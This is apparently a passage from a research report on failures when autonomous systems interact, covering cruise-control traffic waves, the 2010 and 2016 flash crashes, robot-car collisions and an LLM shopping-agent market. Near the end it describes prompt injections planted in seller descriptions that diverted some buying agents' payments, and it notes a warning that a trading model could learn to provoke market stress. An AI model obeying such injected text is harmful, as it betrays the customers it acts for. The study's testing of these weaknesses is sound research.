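People cause these waves too. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove round a circular track at an even spacing. A traffic jam formed without any obstacle or bottleneck, because small variations in driving grew as they travelled round the ring. After the tests by Gunter and colleagues, a co-author told Vanderbilt University, in *road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* (2019), that driver-assistance systems could not yet overcome the worst human driving habits behind such jams, which is a milder criticism than saying the systems make traffic worse.

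Ciuffo and colleagues compared the two directly on the track with slopes. They calculated how much more energy the followers needed at the wheels than the lead car. This difference rises when cars keep braking and accelerating.

| Followers | Extra energy at 30 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 13.6% | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Cruise control, longest gap | 9.6% | 21.9% | 2.4% |
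| Cruise control, shortest gap | 28.9% | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| Cruise control, shortest gap except for cars in the middle at the longest | 20.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |

Cruise control did clearly worse than people at the shortest gap, but better at two of the three speeds at the longest gap. The comparison probably overstates how well people normally drive, because the organisers warned the human drivers by radio of trouble ahead and told them to be neither aggressive nor passive.

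Stop-and-go waves are therefore an old problem, and these tests do not show that automation created it. Attentive drivers in dense traffic look several cars ahead and can ease off before the car directly in front brakes, but Korbmacher and colleagues say that commercial cruise control lacks such anticipation. Automated cars also vary less than human drivers do. Cars of one model with the same software and settings should amplify the same frequencies, so several in a row will keep adding to the same wave. Such rows are rare while few drivers use cruise control, but they become more common as its use spreads.

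### Cars that damp waves

Gains multiply, so one well-designed car can make up for several poor ones. A car that passes on only a quarter of a disturbance more than cancels the effect of seven cars that each have a gain of 1.2. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Stern and colleagues with 21 cars on a circular track. Waves appeared while people drove all the cars. When a controller that kept a long time gap took over one car, traffic became noticeably smoother.

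A circular track helps the controller, because every wave comes back to the same car. On an open road, a wave can start to grow again behind the car that damped it. In 2023 the CIRCLES project ran a larger trial in real traffic, using 100 vehicles with automated speed control. Some of that control was learned by trial and error in simulation, and Korbmacher and colleagues report that the learned controller improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves.

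Even ordinary systems can help if they are set differently. When Ciuffo and colleagues set cars in the middle of a line to the longest gap and the rest to the shortest, the whole line needed 6% to 10% less energy in their four comparisons. An unstable system also does not amplify every disturbance. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that one electric car's cruise control failed the test of string stability, but a simulated line of moderate length could still damp some disturbances.

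Another remedy, besides a long gap, is for a car to watch two vehicles ahead. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* that a car could do this with its own radar, and that it would be enough for string stability in a wide range of conditions without vehicle-to-vehicle messages.

Unlike the braking assumptions, string stability can be tested one car at a time. For small disturbances, the gain of a mixed line is the product of its cars' gains, so if every car's gain is at most 1, the line's is too. A manufacturer can measure its own car's gain behind a lead car that follows a script, without knowing anything about its rivals' designs. This supports the view that ordinary safety engineering is enough, because here testing each car separately can protect the whole line.

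However, the calculation depends on using the right test and holds only for small disturbances. In the Hungarian tests, some cars set to the longest following gap stopped detecting the car in front on a bend and accelerated towards their set speed. Knoop and colleagues suspect that limited engine power made the catching-up worse in their line of cars. A car's measured gain does not account for either problem.

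Manufacturers also have little commercial reason to lower the gain. The benefit goes to the cars behind, which competitors may have made, while the buyer gets a firmer response or a longer gap that other drivers move into. Dutch drivers cut into the line of cars that Knoop and colleagues were driving even at the shortest gap settings. The law did not require a lower gain either when Ciuffo and colleagues were writing. Regulators treated cruise control as a comfort feature under the driver's responsibility, and the first United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping set minimum time gaps similar to those in the Hungarian tests but did not require string stability. Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require string stability for cruise control and for all future automated cars.

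## Interactions too fast for people to interrupt

If the booksellers' programs had followed the same rules but completed a round every 10 milliseconds instead of once a day, they would have taken the price from $100 to $23 million in about half a second, too fast for anyone to stop them.

When people operate both machines, they also watch how the machines interact. Two drivers who keep moving into the same gap soon notice that something is wrong, and one of them stops or waves the other through. Neither driver needs to have foreseen the problem, so this safeguard works even for interactions that a developer has missed. When both machines are autonomous, the safeguard remains only if a person is watching and the exchange is slow enough to interrupt.

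### How long a person has

Suppose that a disturbance grows by a factor $g$ at each exchange, and that each exchange takes a time $\tau$. The disturbance reaches $L$ times its original size after

$$t = \tau\,\frac{\ln L}{\ln g}$$

If harm begins at that size, a person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act within the time $t$. If each exchange takes 10 milliseconds and enlarges the disturbance by 1%, the disturbance grows by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, over the 200 exchanges that fit in two seconds. The table shows the effect of the time per exchange when growth stays at 1%.

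| Time per exchange | Growth after 2 seconds | Growth after 10 seconds | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 7.3 times | About 21,000 times | 2.3 seconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 1.2 times | 2.7 times | 23 seconds |
| 1 second | 1.02 times | 1.1 times | Nearly 4 minutes |

Two seconds gives a person little time to intervene. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) note in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that she is in trouble. After noticing a problem, someone supervising software must still work out which program is responsible and how to stop it.

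The growth is usually limited because traders run out of money and brakes reach their maximum force. Vehicles also have mass, so a car that recalculates its path ten times a second cannot change its speed much between calculations. The slowdowns in the cruise-control tests developed slowly enough for drivers to step in, and several did. A driverless taxi has no driver to step in, which is a bigger problem than the speed of the interaction. The fastest loops are most likely where systems exchange only information, and financial markets have the best records of such loops.

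### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the fall to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and people and programs traded it only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

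The sequence ran as follows, in New York time:

1. **Before 2:32 p.m.** Bad news about European government debt had unsettled the market. The value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
2. **2:32.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
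3. **2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, probably bought much of the first batch. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts.
4. **2:41 to 2:44.** These firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process, and the mutual fund's program sold faster because trading volume had risen. The price fell by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market.
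5. **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** With few other buyers left, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded over 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.
6. **2:45:28.** The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Step 4 contains a feedback loop between programs from different firms. If each contract that the mutual fund's program sells sets off $m$ contracts of trading, the loop gain is $0.09m$, which exceeds 1 when $m$ is above about 11. Rapid resale can produce large multiples. In the 14 seconds of step 5, the high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. This calculation is only a rough guide to what happened, because much of the volume had other causes. By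 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all investors making longer-term sales had together sold more than 80,000.

The program's designer had treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That is usually reasonable, but volume stopped being a good sign once traders were passing the same contracts around. On 6 May the company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the first 75,000 had taken it more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

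Most of the crash was slow enough for people to interrupt. Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the sale and the pause, so someone at the mutual fund company could have stopped its program. But the final drop was too fast for anyone to judge whether to intervene. Duffy (2010), testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of the exchange's owner, put it at 12.75 points, or about 1.2% of the price, in about 500 milliseconds. It came from the sale of only 1,100 contracts by several participants.

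### Why the pause worked, and what it left out

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out, according to IFM (2011), a financial-markets institute. The pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return while the price stood still. It did not stop the original seller, the mutual fund, whose program kept selling until about 2:51, as the price rose.

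The 2010 recovery alone cannot prove that the trading pause caused it, because sudden price moves can also reverse without one. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and fell back without any halt in the related futures. But in 2010 prices turned so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely.

Trouble in individual shares continued after the pause. At about 2:45, many trading firms' own systems stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to find out whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges might cancel its trades. Some firms returned with less generous offers, some traded by hand, and many withdrew altogether.

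Each of these cut-offs protected the firm that had installed it, but together they removed the buyers on whom other firms relied. Orders were then filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only to meet their duty to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled these trades.

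Investigators have disagreed about how much the large order contributed to the crash. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said that the order's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading and that its own controls had worked as designed. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a share of daily trading is a poor measure of an order's effect during a few minutes with hardly any buyers. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, also found no single culprit. According to the trade newsletter Opalesque, his colleague Scott O'Malia said that the algorithms had operated as programmed. If so, checking each program against its own specification would not have prevented the crash.

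### The fall in sterling in October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost almost 9% of its value against the dollar in 38 seconds. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, examined the event with help from the Bank of England. BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) gives these prices from one of the main trading platforms:

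| London time | Dollars per pound | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.2600 | Heavy selling began |
| 00:07:11 | 1.2494 | Trading was still orderly |
| 00:07:15 | 1.2400 | The Chicago exchange paused sterling futures for 10 seconds, and dealers elsewhere began quoting much worse prices |
| 00:07:34 | 1.2000 | Standing offers to buy pounds had run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | The pound reached its lowest price on this platform |

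By 00:20 the price had settled about 2.2% below its starting level. A person who noticed the first drop immediately had half a minute before the price reached its lowest point, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find out whether the news justified the fall.

BIS doubts that the event had a single cause. The *Financial Times* article that early commentators blamed, about the French president's demands over Brexit, appeared ten seconds after the fall began and contained no new information. A mistyped order or deliberate manipulation remains possible, though there is almost no hard evidence for either. The data are anonymous and come from two trading venues that each normally handle perhaps 5–10% of sterling trading.

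The evidence for what made the fall worse is stronger. Banks that have sold options, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate, often have to sell pounds as the pound falls to keep their position balanced. They sometimes automate this selling without regard to how many buyers there are. Figures from 12 large dealers suggest that this hedging and customers' standing orders to sell could together have produced up to £3.5 billion of sales. The two venues traded just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the event. Dealers probably did not make all the potential sales, but the pressure to sell would have run out at about the price where the pound stopped falling.

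People may have contributed too. Trading was thin at that hour, and some firms had staff on duty who knew less about sterling and were allowed to take only small risks. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that dealers then amplified the fall by withdrawing. More than a year after the crash, the regulator still did not know exactly how it began.

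The Chicago exchange's pauses may have done harm this time. The two main electronic platforms for immediate currency trading had no circuit breakers, the rules that stop trading when prices move too far, so trading continued there while the futures market was paused. Some automated dealers checked their own prices against the futures price and had more difficulty offering prices without it. BIS cannot separate the effect of the first pause from that of the price falls just before it. But a halt on one venue does not give buyers time to gather if sellers can keep trading on another.

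### Whether fast traders cause these events

Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very short spikes and crashes. They counted a move if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such moves and argued that markets behave differently on timescales too short for people to take part.

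*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) reached a more favourable view of fast traders. The study examined who was trading during the largest ten-second price changes on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. On average, high-frequency firms supplied liquidity, meaning they offered to trade against the move and so slowed it. The study found little evidence that they caused such moves. But when several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied.

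These findings are compatible because the datasets measure different things. Price records show how often very fast moves happen, but not who traded or why. A single large order that uses up the offers at several prices can produce a spike without any loop between programs. The Nasdaq data identify trades by high-frequency firms as a group, so they can show whether the group worsened or softened a typical move. But they show little about what happened inside each ten-second period, and an average over thousands of moves can hide a few dangerous ones.

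The best data on the Flash Crash record each E-Mini trade by account. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used them to compare 6 May with the previous three days, and concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. These traders tend to buy or sell the last few contracts at one price just before the price moves, then place new orders at the next price. In calm conditions, this makes the price change only a few milliseconds sooner. When nearly everyone is selling, it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner.

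In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that these traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. This fits a common feature of interaction failures, in which programs may keep following their usual rules while the conditions that made those rules harmless disappear. The account data cover one contract on four days, so they don't show how common this is. The researchers also could not measure how much fast trading costs slower dealers, because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

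More recently, authorities have begun to consider trading programs that learn their own strategies. The Bank of England (2025), in *Financial Stability in Focus*, warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and worsen a shock by reacting in the same way. It also warned that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Bank presented both as possibilities, not as findings about a past crash. Studies that cover only today's fast traders, whose rules people mostly wrote, may miss these risks.

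### A wargame about autonomous forces

Military forces pose the same problem with higher stakes. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at RAND, an American research organisation. Players acted as governments in a future crisis in East Asia and commanded forces that included autonomous systems. They could choose how freely those systems acted, and they used this choice to signal resolve to the other side.

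In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Letting a system act without approval may show that a government is serious, but it also removes the delay in which either government could reconsider. The game also suggested that manned systems may deter an opponent better than unmanned ones.

A single game is weak evidence about how often this would happen. People decided what the imaginary weapons could do, and different players might have chosen more cautious settings. Players also don't face the loss of life that real leaders would risk by escalating. The game helps identify a possible route to accidental conflict, but estimating its likelihood would require a series of games with varied rules.

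### Pauses, speed limits and cut-offs

Financial regulators have tried several ways to restore the time to react that automation takes away from people. In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee said the five-second trading pause had worked in the Flash Crash. But it doubted that five seconds, in which only programs can respond, would be enough if real news had caused the fall. It therefore suggested a second, longer pause if buyers do not return after the first.

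Longer pauses also have drawbacks. After the crash, exchanges tried a rule that stopped trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger the halt, which continued even if willing buyers appeared at once. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee preferred to begin with a price band, which allows trades only within a set range and leads to a full pause only if the price stays at the edge of that range. US exchanges have since adopted such bands.

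Another approach is to slow the programs, for example by limiting how many messages each trader can send, which lengthens $\tau$ in the earlier formula. Kirilenko and colleagues opposed taxes and limits of this sort because traders would pass the costs on to their customers. They favoured short pauses when orders become badly unbalanced, followed by an organised reopening. Their objection seems fair for ordinary trading, where speed does little damage, and a pause disrupts trading only on the rare occasions when one is needed.

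A firm can also install its own cut-off without agreement from competitors, but many firms may use theirs at the same moment, as they did in 2010 and 2016. In the 2016 sterling event, dealers' halts lasted from two to 30 minutes, and many firms needed a manager's approval to restart. Many said afterwards that they were content to have stayed out. BIS observes that still more cautious settings could be sensible for each firm but bad for the market as a whole.

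When systems interact too fast for people to interrupt, the best control covers everybody, takes effect automatically and gives people or slower programs time to respond. A financial exchange can provide this because every order passes through its computers. Nothing else has to happen while the exchange holds the orders, and regulators can cancel some of the worst trades later.

Vehicles on a road have no such exchange. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 metres during a five-second pause in its decisions. It could brake instead, but the car behind would then have to respond. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and nobody can undo a collision. A quarry where one fleet control system directs all the driverless carriers is closer to an exchange, since its operator could order them all to stop together, but cars from rival firms have no common operator.

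Making the machines respond more slowly can even be harmful. The cruise-control cars amplified slowdowns partly because they responded late. Cars therefore need to respond quickly, even though this leaves people less time to intervene.

A more promising equivalent of a price band on the road is a software limit on how hard a car may accelerate, brake or steer in response to another vehicle. The car keeps moving and making decisions within that limit. The limit must still allow an emergency stop, so it cannot prevent every dangerous reaction. Developers also have to set it before the cars meet, since a person watching the encounter would have little time to correct a bad choice.

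## How one system misreads another

The rules described so far work only if each car responds to what the other vehicle is actually doing. RSS, for instance, assumes positions and speeds are known, but a real car has to estimate them from its sensors and then predict what the other vehicle will do next. That prediction can be wrong even when the two developers agree on every braking limit.

### From detection to plan

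Suppose a driverless car approaches a junction where a van is waiting to pull out. The car's software repeats five steps several times a second:

1. Detect: group the points measured by lasers, radar and cameras into objects, one of which is about 5 m long and stands beside the junction.
2. Classify: label that object as a van and not, say, a wall.
3. Infer intent: estimate from the van's position and recent movement whether it is parked, waiting or about to turn.
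4. Forecast: calculate the paths the van could take over the next few seconds and how likely each one is.
5. Plan: choose a path for the car that stays clear of the likely ones.

Each step relies on the one before, so an early mistake affects every step after it. If the software labels the van as a wall, it will not predict any movement.

Traffic rules make forecasting easier because they rule out many paths, but *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 review, points out that people often break them, for example by speeding or running red lights. Developers therefore train forecasting models on recordings of real traffic. *Towards Human-Like Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that driving habits are stable and recurrent enough to make such forecasts more accurate.

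A model trained on human driving learns people's habits. It may learn that a car edging forward at a junction is about to pull out, and that drivers seldom reverse out of a junction they have just entered. But an automated car might edge forward or reverse out because of an error in its sensor data, which nobody outside the car can see.

Automated cars also stop in places where people would not. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a routing error sent a driverless Waymo taxi onto a motorway near San Francisco in October 2025. The car was not qualified for motorways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles passed it safely, but a fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

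Braking for something that is not there does not seem to cause many of Waymo's crashes. Of 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, 48 involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. Understanding AI found only a couple that may have followed such braking.

A driver who comes across a car stopped on a motorway will probably assume it has broken down, which is a safe assumption unless the car starts moving again.

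### The collision between Talos and Skynet

In November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for autonomous vehicles, on a disused air force base in California. Eleven full-size vehicles drove among each other and human-driven cars. A person in a chase car followed each autonomous vehicle and could pause it by radio.

About four and a half hours into the race, a vehicle from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called Talos, hit one from Cornell University, called Skynet. Both were moving slowly, suffered only scrapes and went on to finish. The two teams then compared their vehicles' logs and published a joint account. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, give this sequence:

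| What Skynet did | Why | How Talos responded |
|---|---|---|
| Drove about two car lengths into the junction and stopped | Its software had detected an obstacle that did not exist | Found a way past Skynet's chase car |
| Reversed back over the stop line | Its procedure for blocked lanes recommended a fresh approach to the turn | Stopped beside the chase car, because Skynet was now where Talos was heading |
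| Drove forward a car length and stopped again | Small sensor errors made the turn look too tight | Drove to the stop line, found nothing coming from the left and set off round Skynet |
| Moved forward at about 1.5 m/s | A slight change in the sensor data made the turn look possible | Continued its turn across the front of Skynet |

Skynet had trouble with this corner because its software drew the lane as straight-sided shapes between map points, which cut off part of the bend. Concrete barriers took up much of what remained, so a small error could make the path look impassable. The false obstacle lasted only about two seconds, but by then Skynet had begun its recovery procedure, which ignored small obstacles on the second attempt and lane boundaries after that. The procedure also forbade a second reverse, to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet waited.

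Talos was beside Skynet only because a bug had made the lane 3 m too wide in its software. Without the bug, it would have queued behind the chase car. Its software classed objects as static or moving, rather than identifying vehicles as such, and counted an object as moving only above 3 m/s. Skynet was travelling at half that speed, so Talos treated it as static and did not predict its movement. Inside junctions, Talos also kept no extra distance in front of or behind static objects, because these were usually signposts, traffic islands or trees.

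Skynet's software ignored Talos in turn, because Talos was outside the lane boundaries the software had drawn. The lasers on Skynet's sides measured position poorly and did not measure speed, so the software began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before the collision. By then Skynet was between Talos on its left and concrete on its right.

At 0.55 seconds before contact, Talos's software found that its path was blocked. It began an emergency stop but kept the steering from its last plan, which turned it towards Skynet. DARPA paused Talos 0.4 seconds before contact, too late to prevent the collision.

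### What caused it

MIT's engineers had a reason for the 3 m/s threshold, though it looks careless in hindsight. As a car moves, its sensors detect different parts of a wall, which can make the wall seem to be moving. An earlier version of the software had tried to recognise vehicles by their size and position. During a test in June 2007, the software briefly lost track of a waiting car, treated that car as a new arrival when it found it again, and drove out of turn.

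Cornell's engineers made the opposite compromise. Their software assigned sensor readings to objects by probability, which let it track slow vehicles but sometimes produced false obstacles. Each method had a known weakness, and the collision required both. A false obstacle made Skynet stop and start in a junction, and Talos did not detect the slow start because of its threshold.

Talos's forecasting rules assumed that something standing still in a junction would stay there. MIT's team had written the rules by hand, so the collision does not show the failure of a model trained on human driving. But such a model could learn a similar assumption, because people rarely stop in an empty junction on a clear day, wait and then drive off while another car is passing.

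MIT could have found part of the problem without Cornell's help, by testing Talos next to a human-driven car moving at walking pace. But a person in Skynet's place would probably have seen Talos alongside and stayed put, and one in Talos's place would probably have given Skynet more room. Earlier in the race, a chase-car driver found Skynet stopped in the wrong lane and drove onto the kerb to avoid it, although there was room to pass on the road.

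Fletcher and colleagues counted seven collisions or close calls between robots in six hours of racing. In four of them, Talos's software misjudged a vehicle that had stopped or was creeping. At one junction, Talos gave way to a vehicle called Odin until Odin stopped. The software used a vehicle's current speed to predict when it would arrive, so it treated the way as clear once Odin was stationary. Both then moved off, and Talos had to brake and swerve. The four cases suggest a systematic fault, though the count relied on the webcast and vehicle logs and may have missed incidents between robots whose logs were unavailable to the team.

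### "Surprisingly human-like"

Bryan Salesky, the Argo AI chief executive who remembered "surprisingly human-like" interactions, was talking about this race. He had helped build the winning car, which appears in none of the seven incidents. Digital Trends quotes him praising "the advanced systems", so less advanced ones may have done worse.

Fletcher and colleagues agree that the robots mostly drove predictably and safely, but write that neither Talos nor Skynet drove in a way a human driver would have found "sensible". In The Register's *Living with robots* (2007), a reporter at the race describes watching Cornell's vehicle stop and start, an inch or two at a time, for about 15 minutes. The robots could drive predictably for most of the six hours and still collide during a few strange minutes.

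Salesky argues that a variety of designs makes automated driving more robust. Variety makes it less likely that one fault will disable every car, but it also gives each car more kinds of behaviour to predict.

### Proposed remedies

Fletcher and colleagues suggest combining the tracking of moving objects with software that recognises vehicles from camera images. When they tried such software on Talos's recordings, it detected Skynet and the chase car in only some frames and misclassified trees and clutter as vehicles. Several other teams had marked any object that had once moved, so that their software would continue to classify a queuing car as a car. This does not help with a vehicle that has been still since it came into view.

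Even with perfect recognition, a driverless car would still have the harder problem of predicting which stationary cars are about to move. Skynet looked much like a parked car, and a street may have dozens of those. A driverless car would make little progress if it kept clear of the space in front of every one of them, but otherwise it would sometimes pull in front of one that was about to leave.

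Two other suggestions concern planning and would make a misreading less dangerous but no less likely. The first is to let the software cross a lane boundary in an emergency to avoid a crash. The second is to provide better maps, because both teams had tuned their vehicles to get into lane quickly in case of oncoming traffic, even though this road was one-way.

The last proposal is for vehicles to announce their intentions by radio, which Fletcher and colleagues expect to work better than eye contact between drivers. They acknowledge that many vehicles would lack the equipment and that some would send inaccurate data. A vehicle also cannot announce a move before it has planned one. Skynet set off because a small fluctuation in its sensor data made the turn look possible, so a moment earlier it could only have reported that it was waiting. A simpler message identifying it as a vehicle that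 might move at any time would have been more useful.

### A robotaxi and a delivery robot

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in West Hollywood hit a pavement delivery robot made by Serve Robotics. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), a video shows the robot crossing the street at night, reaching the kerb, backing up a little and heading for the ramp. Waymo said that the robot paused at the kerb and then drove into the turning lane just as the car entered the junction. The car braked hard and hit the robot at 4 mph. Neither machine was damaged, and the car had no passenger.

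A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that the car's software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object. The software is more cautious around some types of road user, such as pedestrians and children. "Inanimate" is an accurate label for the robot, but a poor basis for predicting its movement because the label also applies to objects that don't move by themselves, such as litter bins. The published account does not establish that the label contributed to the crash. It omits what movement the car had predicted and how the car would have treated a pedestrian who paused in the same spot.

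It is also unclear whether both machines were acting autonomously. Serve said a person was supervising its robot remotely, as was its practice at junctions, so that person may have caused the robot's odd movements at the kerb. The details come from a video and the two companies, and the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles* lists only the TechCrunch report. At most, the crash shows that one company's software can have trouble with another company's unfamiliar machine.

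### Prediction error on automated vehicles

A direct test would take a forecasting model trained on human drivers and compare its errors for human-driven and automated vehicles in similar situations. The usual measure is the average displacement error:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position at time step $t$, $y_t$ is the actual position, and $T$ is the number of steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) classifies this as an open-loop measure because it compares forecasts with a recording, where nobody can react to them.

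Very little work from 2025 or 2026 makes this comparison. The closest is the US Federal Highway Administration's *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), a study of motorway traffic. It fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one vehicle follows another, separately to three groups of vehicles. The root mean square error was 3.12 for automated vehicles, 3.39 for small human-driven vehicles and 5.49 for large human-driven vehicles.

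Automated vehicles were therefore no harder to describe than human drivers. Their fitted settings were also close to those of small human-driven vehicles, with a time gap of 1.53 seconds compared with 1.46 seconds. This suggests that a model fitted to human drivers would describe automated vehicles fairly well in ordinary following, although the study did not report testing this. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) likewise uses one mathematical form to describe the randomness in both kinds of driving.

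Neither result covers stops and restarts at junctions, where the 2007 robots had trouble. An average can also hide the errors that matter. A forecast that stationary objects will stay where they are is nearly always correct, so Talos could have had a very low average prediction error over the race and still hit Skynet.

People also drive differently around automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) used Waymo's motorway recordings to measure how much room drivers leave when they cut in front of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and 9.57 m in front of human drivers, and the difference remained after matching for speed. A model trained only on encounters between human drivers would therefore overestimate the room a Waymo gets. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites related work in which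 the Intelligent Driver Model failed to capture how people change their driving near automated vehicles. But these findings concern people's reactions to machines, and another firm's car might not react in the same way.

Developers could also make their cars easier to predict. *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024) tests a planner that accounts for how well a forecasting model trained on Waymo's recordings can predict the car's path. The simulated car drove more like the human drivers in the recordings when its planner accounted for predictability. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not respond to the car, so the test does not show that two such cars would predict each other better.

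### How buying agents responded to sellers' claims

Software agents have to interpret one another too, usually from text. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, acted for the customers and for the businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

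The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and live music. The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

$V$ is the value of meeting the request, set at twice the average price of the items, and $P$ is the price paid. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who pays $11 for a dish with an average price of $11 gains $11 if the restaurant has live music, and loses $11 if it doesn't.

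The buying agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when sellers were honest and the search returned the three best matches. The researchers then added false or manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some descriptions contained prompt injections, text disguised as system instructions that told buying agents to choose that business or avoid its competitors.

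| Model used by the buying agent | Effect of the manipulative text |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none from any tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Little from most tactics |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little from most tactics, but some from the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injections often diverted all payments to the manipulative seller, and false claims also raised its payments |
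| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | As for GPT-4o, with fake awards and reviews particularly effective |

The prompt injections caused a classification error much like the ones on the road. The buying agent should have treated the injected text as advertising but treated it as an instruction. Better models largely avoided this mistake, which suggests that developers can reduce it without knowing how any particular seller's agent works.

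A second weakness was that every model favored the first offer it received, which sellers could exploit without lying. In tests of offer order, buying agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted the false claims best, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. A developer that tested its buying agent only against dishonest sellers would have missed this bias.

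The market contained no human shoppers, so the experiments do not show whether people would have chosen better. The agents also could not learn from earlier sales. In a real market, a business that discovered the advantage of replying first would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

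## Deciding who gives way

Two cars can each predict correctly that the other is waiting and still get stuck. Suppose they meet head-on in a street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. Both have stopped, and each now has to go or wait. The better choice for each car depends on what the other does.

### The give-way game

Game theorists write such a decision as a table of payoffs. The numbers below are invented and are in seconds lost, with 100 as the average loss from hard braking and possible damage when both cars set off. Car A's payoff comes first in each cell.

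| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | −100, −100 | 0, −3 |
| Car A waits | −3, 0 | −10, −10 |

The cars do best when exactly one of them goes. Either car could be the one to go, and in both cases neither would gain by changing only its own choice. But the table is the same for both cars, so it doesn't show which one should go.

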